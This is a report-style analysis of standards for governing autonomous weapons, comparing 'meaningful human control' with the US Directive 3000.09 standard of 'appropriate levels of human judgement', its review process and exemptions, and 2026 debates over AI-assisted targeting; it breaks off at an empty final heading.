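# Alternatives to meaningful human control for governing autonomous weapons

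## Meaningful human control and the complaints that led to alternatives

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have owned a few of them for decades. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could, from the early 1990s, find and destroy enemy radar emitters, arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Russia deployed a newer example, the V2U, in February 2025. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area until it finds a target to crash into, and it can reportedly carry out an entire attack without an operator.

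Since May 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The best-known standard in those talks is meaningful human control, the principle that humans must keep more than nominal control of, and responsibility for, decisions to use force. The phrase is still in use, and the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve such control in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November. No treaty contains the standard. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the CCW's review conference that same week. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls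 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

Many governments and scholars find meaningful human control too vague, too strict or aimed at the wrong thing, and they have proposed or adopted other standards to replace or supplement it. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Two philosophers at Delft have proposed that the whole system of people and machines should respond to human moral reasons, and that someone in that system should be able to answer for the result. Others propose making the important decisions before launch or restricting the weapon itself, and diplomats in Geneva have tried the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Just Security notes that people often use several of these phrases as synonyms. The phrases set different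 requirements, and the differences are visible even in a single attack.

### One attack, from planning to impact

Suppose an air force wants to disable the radars that guard a stretch of coast, and has a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals. Years earlier, engineers decided which signals the seeker would treat as hostile, testers decided how much error they would accept, and instructors trained the crews. A senior commander now sets the rules of engagement for the campaign, and a more junior one plans this attack. She reads the intelligence on where the radars are and who lives near them, and chooses the munition over other weapons. She then sets the area it may search and how long it may stay there, and an operator launches it.

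From then on, the munition selects its own target. It flies to the box, compares the signals it receives with its library, picks one emitter and dives. If it has a radio link and somebody is watching, that person may have a few seconds to call it off, unless the enemy jams the link. Investigators may later look into who is responsible for the damage.

So people decide a great deal here, nearly all of it before launch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes autonomous weapons in general as weapons that humans program and launch, and that then select their own targets over a wide area within preset parameters (CNAS, 2016). At launch the commander knows what kind of object the munition will hit, but not which one or what will be next to it.

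Specialists describe the human's place in this sequence as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervisor stops it. With humans out of the loop (some writers say "off"), nobody steps in after activation, and human intentions shape what the weapon does only through its programming and the launch order. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if someone is supervising it. Which label applies depends on more than the hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop.

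Whatever the arrangement, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to the attack. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, takes its three central rules on attacks from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones. The munition may strike an air-defence radar but not a radar that only guides airliners.
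- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. One ageing radar may not justify bringing down the apartment block it stands on.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take feasible steps to spare civilians, for instance by sending the munition at night, when the road beside the radar is empty.

Of these, proportionality is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon that picks its own target. The commander has to weigh harm against advantage for every place in the area where the munition might strike, and her estimate becomes more out of date the longer the munition circles.

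### What the advocates ask for

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the Protocol I article on checking new weapons. The group wanted international law to require states to keep each attack under such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving human control to the centre of the debate. Within about a year the idea was a major theme in Geneva, but there was little agreement on what it meant.

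In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) compared the campaigners' statements with the way soldiers use existing weapons and arrived at three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and proper design, testing and training make the weapon controllable. In their view, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range meets these conditions, although the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide.

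They also noticed that people who used the term "meaningful human control" disagreed about its legal force. Some consider it just a way of designing and using weapons so that existing law can work. Others treat it as an additional rule and think a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if it could satisfy distinction and proportionality perfectly. This disagreement recurs in the rest of this report. CNAS took no position on it, and told the Geneva delegates in an April 2015 statement that its components of meaningful human control did not settle whether the concept was useful or whether they should adopt it.

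The fullest statement by advocates is a briefing paper for the 2016 talks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises: a machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding, is not in control either. They name four elements:

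- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes base their legal argument on Article 57 of Protocol I, which places the duty of precautions on those who plan or decide upon an attack. These are humans, who can take precautions only if they know something about where and when force will be used. If "attack" comes to mean a week-long search across a province, they will know too little for the duty to have any content. Roff and Moyes conclude that a human must exercise legal judgement over each attack at the tactical level, not from a distant headquarters, and that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. They infer this duty of control from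 the duty of precaution, and a government can accept the duty of precaution while rejecting the inference.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts allied with the campaign, had gone further in 2014. Its minimum conditions, which Crootof reproduces, include full awareness of the target area, "active cognitive participation in the attack" with time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

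### Three worries behind the principle

International humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) traces the further principle of meaningful human control to three ethical objections to these weapons.

One objection is that robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions the law requires, so giving them military tasks will cause more unlawful killing. Horowitz and Scharre report a related fear, that a malfunctioning weapon could engage a large number of wrong targets. The objection is a prediction about machines, and its accuracy depends on the target. A radar emitter has a recognisable signature, but a fighter who is trying to surrender is much harder to recognise. The prediction could also stop being true, in which case concern about lawfulness would be a reason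 to use the machines.

The Holy See, among others, has stated in Geneva that letting a machine control whether a person lives or dies is wrong however well the machine does it. Some philosophers express this objection in terms of the victim's dignity. Artillery and mines also kill people whom nobody looked at, so defenders of this view need to explain why a sensor makes the difference.

The third worry is the responsibility gap, which arises when no person had the knowledge and control that would make it fair to hold them responsible for a harm. For example, the munition might dive on a weather radar beside a school even though the engineers had tested it properly, the commander's intelligence was good, the operator followed procedure, and nobody intended or foresaw the strike. Naming a culprit does not help much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually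 requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that blaming someone who lacked them is unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that meaningful human control would close the accountability gap, because courts could impose liability on the human in control. Crootof answers that it would not, unless international criminal law changes. An informed, well-trained operator can deploy a well-tested weapon that still does something unpredictable, and investigators will then know who was in charge but find no one who acted wilfully. She proposes that states pay for such harms under a regime of "war torts", which would impose civil liability for serious violations. Roff and Moyes partly allow for this objection, since they suggest refining commanders' duties with notions such as strict liability, recklessness and dereliction of duty. Crootof has the stronger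 argument under current law, because showing that someone was in control is not enough to establish guilt.

### The complaints, and the best replies

Several states told the 2015 Geneva meeting that meaningful human control was too vague and subjective a concept to add anything. The term leaves open what a human must control, which could be the whole weapon, its functions of selecting and attacking, or one attack. Within an attack, a person might control why someone becomes a target, how much force to use, who gets hurt, when, or where. The term also leaves open who must have control. The commander who writes the rules of engagement, the one who orders the strike, the soldier who carries it out and the engineers who build the seeker each control something. On timing, Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse the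 principle but interpret it differently. One takes it to mean a human in the loop, another a human on the loop, and the last nothing more than the original programming. Longer definitions don't settle the dispute, because delegates can argue about "sufficient information" for as long as they argued about "meaningful".

Crootof replies that the vagueness may be useful. States often agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. Existing weapons law is no more exact. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury, and governments have applied both rules for decades while disagreeing about borderline cases. The campaign group Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "meaningful" is general and does not shift with context. But one of Crootof's own examples counts against her.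 Campaigners said that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful as indiscriminate, and the United States answered that mines which deactivate themselves were not. The general rule could not settle the dispute, which ended only for the states that joined a treaty naming the weapon. A vague principle can get delegations talking and still fail when someone tries to use it against an unwilling state.

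Critics who consider meaningful human control too strict object mainly to the robot arms control committee's list of requirements. Taken literally, requiring full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack would rule out most projectiles ever used, because a projectile such as a catapult stone can't be recalled after launch. The serious cases involve defensive systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) describes vehicle systems that shoot down incoming rockets and automatic modes that keep ships and bases from being overwhelmed by many missiles at once. Many nations use these systems under human supervision. Such a system may have to fire before a person knows of the threat, so requiring deliberation would leave the crew exposed. Campaigners knew that in some deployed systems the weapon already made the final choice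 of target, as Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) acknowledged.

One response is to read the principle less literally. Roff and Moyes accept that a single attack can involve several applications of force against several objects, so a captain who switches on a missile defence for a short engagement in open sea might well keep control of it. They also concede that nobody has fixed how far apart those objects may be or how long an attack may last, and a state with a wide-area weapon will want generous limits. Crootof instead proposes a minimum standard in which distinction, proportionality and precautions come first, and she would reject any definition of control that raises the risk to soldiers and civilians. In her view, if a precision-guided munition spares more people than a piloted bomber, the commander should be free to choose it.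 Her proposal deals well with the worry about unlawful killing, but it doesn't answer the objection that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine is.

The remaining suspicion is that the principle treats human control as an end when it is only a means. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, finds five purposes behind calls for control and argues that each requires a human in a different place. For safety and precision, the person should go wherever evidence shows that human and machine together make the fewest mistakes, which may be only at deployment. Responsibility allows more freedom, and even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the last link before the killing. Democratic consent requires involving the people whom the system affects. Sometimes an institution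 wants only the appearance of control, to keep public trust. If a rule does not state its purpose, a designer cannot use it to decide which of these to build. Such a rule may also put a person where automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes the check worthless.

Advocates can accept most of this criticism. Davidovic wants them to state the purpose of control but doesn't ask them to drop the requirement, and she accepts that one call for control may have several purposes. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three jobs: to prevent harm from a malfunctioning weapon, to be someone who can be held responsible, and to ensure that people, not machines, make decisions about life and bodily integrity. The complaint doesn't apply to the third job, because there the human decision is itself the end. It does apply to the safety argument, since anyone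 who defends control because it prevents mistakes has to give up a particular human check if trials show that the check causes more mistakes than it catches.

### Scope and enforceability

Because these standards differ so much, this report compares them mainly on two criteria, scope and enforceability. Scope is which weapons, people and moments a standard covers. Enforceability has four parts: whom the standard binds, what would show a breach, who can see that evidence, and what the consequences are.

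Meaningful human control, as Roff and Moyes formulated it, covers everything from weapon design to accountability, though it centres on the tactical commander at the moment of each attack. It is much weaker on enforcement. Some scholars think it already binds all states as customary law because few have opposed it, but no treaty establishes it. Whether a commander breached it would depend largely on what she knew and whether she exercised judgement, and the evidence for that is in the mission records and memories of the force that made the strike. An outside investigator may find a wrecked radar and dead civilians at the site, but the wreckage looks much the same whether an operator studied the target for ten minutes or never saw it. The principle also carries no penalty of its own, though the ordinary law of command responsibility may apply if the strike was a war crime.

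## Appropriate levels of human judgement in United States policy

The United States has had its own standard since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The directive, an internal order that binds the Department of Defense's services, commands and agencies, does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 at 24 pages, up from 15 by Breaking Defense's count, but its substance barely changed. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the components of meaningful human control and by then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*.

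The central sentence of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) states that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" human judgement, so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force. The 2012 version used "shall", which marks an obligation in legal drafting. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the change to "will", though a Pentagon official had told campaigners that it only followed the department's style guide.

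### What the sentence requires

"Designed to allow" is a duty on the people who build the weapon. They meet it if a commander could exercise judgement, whether or not any commander does. Other paragraphs require the heads of the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise such judgement, and require those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. If the commander in the radar attack had launched her munition without looking at the intelligence, she would have broken the duty of care, but the engineers would still have met the design requirement.

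The requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgement does not mean that a human must approve each target. It applies to autonomous weapon systems, which by the Department of Defense's definition need no such approval once activated. If "appropriate levels" always meant approving each target, nobody could use these weapons autonomously under the directive. The United States confirmed this reading in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts text on autonomous weapons. The paper describes the wording as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" programmed to make choices about targets.

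The directive requires that "commanders and operators" be able to exercise judgement. Its glossary defines an operator as anyone who operates a platform or weapon system, but does not define "commander". The directive also does not specify a commander's rank or how judgement should be divided between commanders and operators. An operator who launches a weapon on orders may therefore exercise almost no judgement, provided that a commander has exercised enough. Roff and Moyes would not accept this if the commander were in a distant headquarters.

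These people judge "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of a target. A decision to use force can cover a whole mission, including whether to attack the coastal radars at all, with which weapon, over what area, for how long and at what risk to the people who live there. A commander who has settled those questions has judged a use of force, even though the munition selects the emitter.

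The directive does not define "judgment" either. In the 2018 paper, the United States says that the commander must make the legal judgements IHL requires, including those on distinction and proportionality, and that the machine need not be able to make them. People can make these judgements in advance by confining the weapon to an area that is a military objective as a whole, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews shell an area. They can also give the weapon a sensor for a signature that civilian objects generally do not produce, such as the emissions of an enemy radar.

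The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, domains of warfare, operational settings and functions of a single weapon. According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN had already explained in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague for this reason. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Britain and NATO also use "appropriate" in their own standards.

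### The case for judgement over control

American officials have resisted the word "control" in Geneva, and the 2018 paper holds their fullest explanation. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. When people use force, what matters is that the force carries out the intentions of commanders and operators, including their intention to obey the law.
2. Control over a weapon does not guarantee judgement. An operator can command every function of it and still press the approve button by reflex.
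3. Judgement does not require that kind of control. A commander can think hard about an attack and then launch a weapon that acts alone.
4. How much human involvement best carries out those intentions depends on the weapon, the setting and the function.
5. A standard should therefore ask for judgement at whatever level suits the case, and should not fix a minimum of human control.

The premise about intention is demanding, because the United States counts even a strike on an authorised target as an "unintended engagement" if the facts change significantly after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides agree a cease-fire. A munition circling over the coast with a jammed radio link cannot receive news of a cease-fire. To deal with this, the directive requires the weapon to be designed to finish within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and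 otherwise to stop or request further input. But intention becomes a weaker test as it becomes more general. If the commander meant "destroy the hostile radars in this box", nearly every hostile radar in the box fits her intention, including the one on the roof of an apartment block. Only her proportionality assessment protects the residents, and she made it before anyone knew which radar the munition would strike.

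The most persuasive part of the American case is the example of an operator who merely presses a button. The United States describes this operator as having "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" but no judgement. Roff and Moyes, who advocate human control, deny that the operator is in control at all. Both sides consider the arrangement worthless and disagree only about whether to call it control. The example shows that having hands on the controls is not enough, but it does not refute the fuller demand, made by most advocates, for information, time and a chance to intervene.

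The 2018 paper illustrates the claim that judgement does not require control with an odd example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. Engineers can safely program this response years ahead because a pilot's wish not to hit the ground never changes. The decision to sink a particular ship, however, depends on facts that a commander may not have when she launches a weapon. The paper's other examples, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, fit better. Both sense a category of target and guide themselves to it. With such weapons, judgement does not require control as long as the facts that the commander weighed remain true, which is more likely during a shell's flight than during a day of loitering.

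Premise 4 is hard to deny. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis system and the Patriot missile battery hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, and few people would prefer the gunner. But the premise does not establish the conclusion, because a standard can vary with circumstances and still have a minimum. To rule out a minimum, the United States needs a further argument, and the paper contains two. The first is that IHL has never protected control as such, because control is a means and "should not be, an end in itself". Anyone who thinks that a human ought to make the decision to kill, whatever the results, will reject this. The second is that technology moves so fast that any codified standard would soon be obsolete. That is a good reason not to write rules about sensors or screens, but it applies poorly to rules about people. A requirement that the commander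 know what area her weapon will search, and who is likely to be there, would still make sense however much the seeker improved.

### A known ship and a search for a ship

When a weapon does the final aiming, the commander still has to judge both the target and the area the weapon will search. Suppose a patrol aircraft has identified an enemy frigate and a commander orders a homing missile fired at it. The missile flies for ten minutes before its seeker switches on. At 30 knots, the frigate could by then have moved five nautical miles in any direction, so the seeker has to cover a circle of about 80 square nautical miles. The commander has already determined which ship this is, that it is a lawful target and that sinking it justifies the harm she expects. She still has to judge whether anything else might be inside the circle when the seeker switches on. If a ferry route crosses it, she can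 wait or have the missile fired from closer in, since halving the flight time cuts the circle's area to a quarter.

Under the directive, this missile is a semi-autonomous weapon because it is meant to engage only a target that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense requires crews using such "fire and forget" munitions to rely on procedures that maximise the probability that the seeker will find only the chosen targets in its field of search, so the people who write those procedures exercise some of the judgement.

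Now give the same commander less information. She knows only that a frigate left port last night, and she sends a loitering munition to search a stretch of sea, compare each ship with a stored profile and dive on the first match. This munition is autonomous. She has chosen a type of ship, and the glossary excludes a general class or type from the "specific target group" that an operator can select. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) covers this situation, in which a weapon engages targets that the commander did not know of when she activated it. American officials accept that IHL allows this, and they list the information that should go into her estimate of civilian harm:

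- which civilians and civilian objects are in the area while the weapon operates;
- how well the weapon selects and engages military objectives;
- what risk civilians run when it hits one;
- how many military objectives it could engage there;
- how effective the precautions are.

Some invented figures show how these items interact. Suppose the munition recognises the frigate 95 times in 100 and mistakes a merchant ship for it once in 100. If the area holds the frigate and 40 merchant ships, and the munition meets them in random order, it will dive on a merchant ship about 18% of the time. If a notice to mariners has reduced the merchant ships to four, the figure is about 2%. The weapon is the same in both cases and nobody steers it, so the difference comes entirely from the commander's decisions about where and when to send it and whom to warn first. Besides notices to mariners, the United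 States mentions monitoring the weapon, rounds that destroy themselves in flight, and torpedoes that sink if they miss.

A commander who fires at a known ship is judging that ship, while one who orders a search is judging a population of ships she will mostly never see. The United States holds that either kind of judgement can be appropriate. That is reasonable on an empty ocean, but in a busy strait she may have little idea how many merchant ships are nearby, and the error rate she relies on may come from trials in quieter waters.

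An attack on known targets can also turn into a search after launch, without anyone having decided on one. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's original choice still covers each tank. A flotilla that disperses raises the same problem.

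### Whether "appropriate" has a floor

The main objection to the American standard is that any level of judgement could qualify. Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) also found that the 2012 text and its procedures leave the level unspecified. The Pentagon used the word "appropriate" again in its 2020 principles for military AI, which the directive now incorporates, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Fortune (2020) that it was "open to a lot of interpretations". Horowitz himself said that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. If so, an official could let a weapon hunt for targets across a province for a week and call the level of judgement appropriate without contradicting the standard's wording.

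American officials reply that other rules set the minimum. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. In a later paper, the United States (2019) described IHL as a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy and said that internal testing and legal review are essential to implementing it. The directive's own duty of care is also part of this reply.

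IHL is the main constraint in United States policy. A commander who knows nothing about shipping in the area cannot estimate the harm to civilians or weigh it against the military advantage, so IHL prohibits her from launching the weapon. This rules out attacks made without human judgement and many careless ones, but it is a low minimum standard. In the 2020 commentaries, the United States holds that a decision must be assessed on the information available at the time, and that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction does not in itself violate IHL. The commentaries set no limit on how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. The United States is also not a party to Additional Protocol I, from which Roff and Moyes derive their duty to judge each attack, although it accepts that commanders must take feasible precautions.

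Testing sets a minimum standard for the machine. Trials must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, but "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. Even a strict standard would not ensure human judgement, since a munition could pass every test and leave its commander with very little to judge. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that nobody can exhaustively test software that goes on learning, and they quote a Pentagon study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

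The design rule that an engagement must stay within the time and area the commander and operator intended comes closer to what the critics want. A weapon can comply with no human involved, by ending the engagement itself, so Firlej and Taeihagh read too much into the rule when they treat it as a second kind of human control, a "finger on the button" for emergencies. The rule does presuppose that somebody has limits in mind, but it does not restrict how wide those limits may be.

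The duty of "appropriate care" adds the least, because it repeats the disputed word "appropriate" and its firm requirements come from the law, safety rules and rules of engagement listed beside it. Rules of engagement can be strict, for example by requiring visual identification of every ship, but the armed forces write them, can loosen them and usually keep them secret.

The American reply therefore shows that not every level of human judgement qualifies as appropriate. It does not show that "appropriate" sets a minimum of its own, because other rules exclude the levels that do not qualify, and IHL would still exclude some of them if the Pentagon removed the word. People who believe existing law is enough will be satisfied with this, but those who agree with the Holy See that a machine must not decide whether a person dies will think the minimum is wrong. A weapon that selects human beings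 as targets would need approval from top Pentagon officials in a senior review, but the directive does not forbid it.

### Official statements about lethal decisions in 2026

During 2026 American officials repeatedly promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive itself for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The 2023 text does not guarantee this. Its definition of an autonomous weapon refers only to "an operator", whereas the 2012 version referred to intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American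 Scientists recorded. The official may have meant that a person activates every weapon, but "in the loop" usually means approving each engagement, and in that sense the statement is wrong about the directive.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, stayed closer to the written policy. The Association of Defense Communities' *Push For AI in Battle Met with Calls for Caution* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in Tampa that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This is again the argument from intention, which is compatible with a weapon that selects its own target.

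Most of the year's argument was about decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve but does not fire. In March a defence official said the military might have generative AI rank a list of targets and recommend which to strike first, with humans vetting the answers, according to *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), which the Genetic Literacy Project reposted from MIT Technology Review. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading its central sentence does not cover such software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper prompted by the White House's June 2026 order to update the directive, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

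People who vet targets can end up approving them with little judgement. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven, the military's main AI targeting platform, could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. Many people share the work and most targets on a list are never struck, so the figure does not show how long anyone spends on a decision. Manson concludes that commanders still make the final decision but are losing the ability to check what it is based on. Under the distinction the American government drew in 2018 between control and judgement, an approval that nobody can check involves control but little judgement. Checks also depend on accurate data, because a reviewer who consults an outdated record will approve the mistake in it. NOTUS recounts that early in the war with Iran,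 American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

Military doctrine may be moving away from the officials' assurances. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites Bloomberg's account of internal documents to report that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, quotes the changes as describing systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that a human will no longer always pull the trigger. The quotation is too ambiguous to support that conclusion, since "actions" could include moving a sensor or opening a file on a suspected target. If it does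 cover strikes, it describes a human on the loop, which Directive 3000.09 has allowed for since 2012 but which is inconsistent with Admiral Cooper's promise.

Congress is adopting the Pentagon's wording. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the phrase from weapon design to strike planning, and so to software that the directive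 does not cover. NOTUS notes that the text does not describe what that judgement would look like, so staff who approved a machine's strike plan after a quick read could still claim to have exercised it.

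## How the United States enforces its standard

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not specify how much human judgement is appropriate, so that depends on the officials who test and approve each weapon. The directive requires testing, a legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by top Pentagon officials, but everyone who carries out these checks works for the department seeking the weapon.

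### Testing and legal review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the directive covers has to pass tests. Engineers verify its hardware and software, and the service buying it tests it in realistic conditions against an opponent who uses countermeasures. A test of the radar-hunting munition might use emitters that switch off, change frequency or imitate a civilian radar. On major programmes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the armed services, approves the test plans and judges the results. Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which may leave it with fewer people to do this work.

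Testing continues after the first trials because a software update can change what a weapon does. If an update gave the munition a new mode for hunting moving radars, testers would have to examine that mode separately. If it changed how the munition switches between modes, they might have to test the whole weapon again. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram an AI system quickly, so that faults found in use do not remain for months.

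In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether its forces could use a new weapon lawfully. Pentagon lawyers review each planned purchase or modification against domestic and international law, above all the law of war. Because they assess the weapon in general, they might rightly conclude that a munition can lawfully attack isolated air-defence sites, and a commander might still send it unlawfully over a town. A weapon's approval in legal review is therefore no evidence that anyone exercised judgement in a given attack.

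### Senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The officials use a different checklist each time.

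| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the features that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area of an engagement | The design fits what commanders and operators intend | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
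| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The review before fielding is the stricter test of human judgement because it requires a demonstration. Crews might show, for example, that they can plan attacks with the munition and recognise attacks they should refuse. The directive does not specify what a demonstration must include or how well crews must perform. Limits on time and area matter a great deal for a loitering weapon, but they are a separate item only in the design-stage review. The general testing rules still cover them later, but senior officials do not have to verify them separately again.

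Formal development also starts fairly late. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were all at that stage. Prototypes are still subject to the later review, however, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded once troops have it for operational use.

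### Exemptions and the waiver

Some classes of weapon do not need senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as the missile fired at a frigate that someone has already identified;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, from sudden or overwhelming attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
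- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

Except for semi-autonomous weapons, the exempt weapons may target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that equipment often has people inside it. The Pentagon added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. He thought the word "defending" was very broad, because in enemy territory almost any weapon on a drone could count as defending it.

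Whether the radar munition needs senior review can depend on that word. If the air force develops it to clear a coast of radars for bombers, it needs both reviews. But if a supervised version circles above robot boats off the same coast and dives on radars that guide missiles towards them, its developers could argue that it is defending the boats and needs neither. It would still have the same seeker, and the same people would live beside the radars.

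The 2023 revision also extended the base-defence exemption from senior review to networked weapons located away from the base. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site, but this goes further than the text, which still defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that people can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". People would lose that ability if the network failed, however, and no senior official has to consider beforehand what an exempt weapon would do then.

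Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary purchasing process, and purchasing rules are supposed to require a document explaining why the exemption applies. The weak point is that the armed services themselves decide which weapons to submit for senior review. A working group set up in 2023 advises them on which weapons need it, but only when they ask. If a service interprets an exemption too broadly, the officials who might object may never see the weapon.

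The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if a reviewing official requests it. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping this power in 2023. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last. A waiver removes only the senior review. The service must still test the weapon, have lawyers review it and design it to allow human judgement, but no senior official has to confirm that the service has done so.

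### What is known about its use

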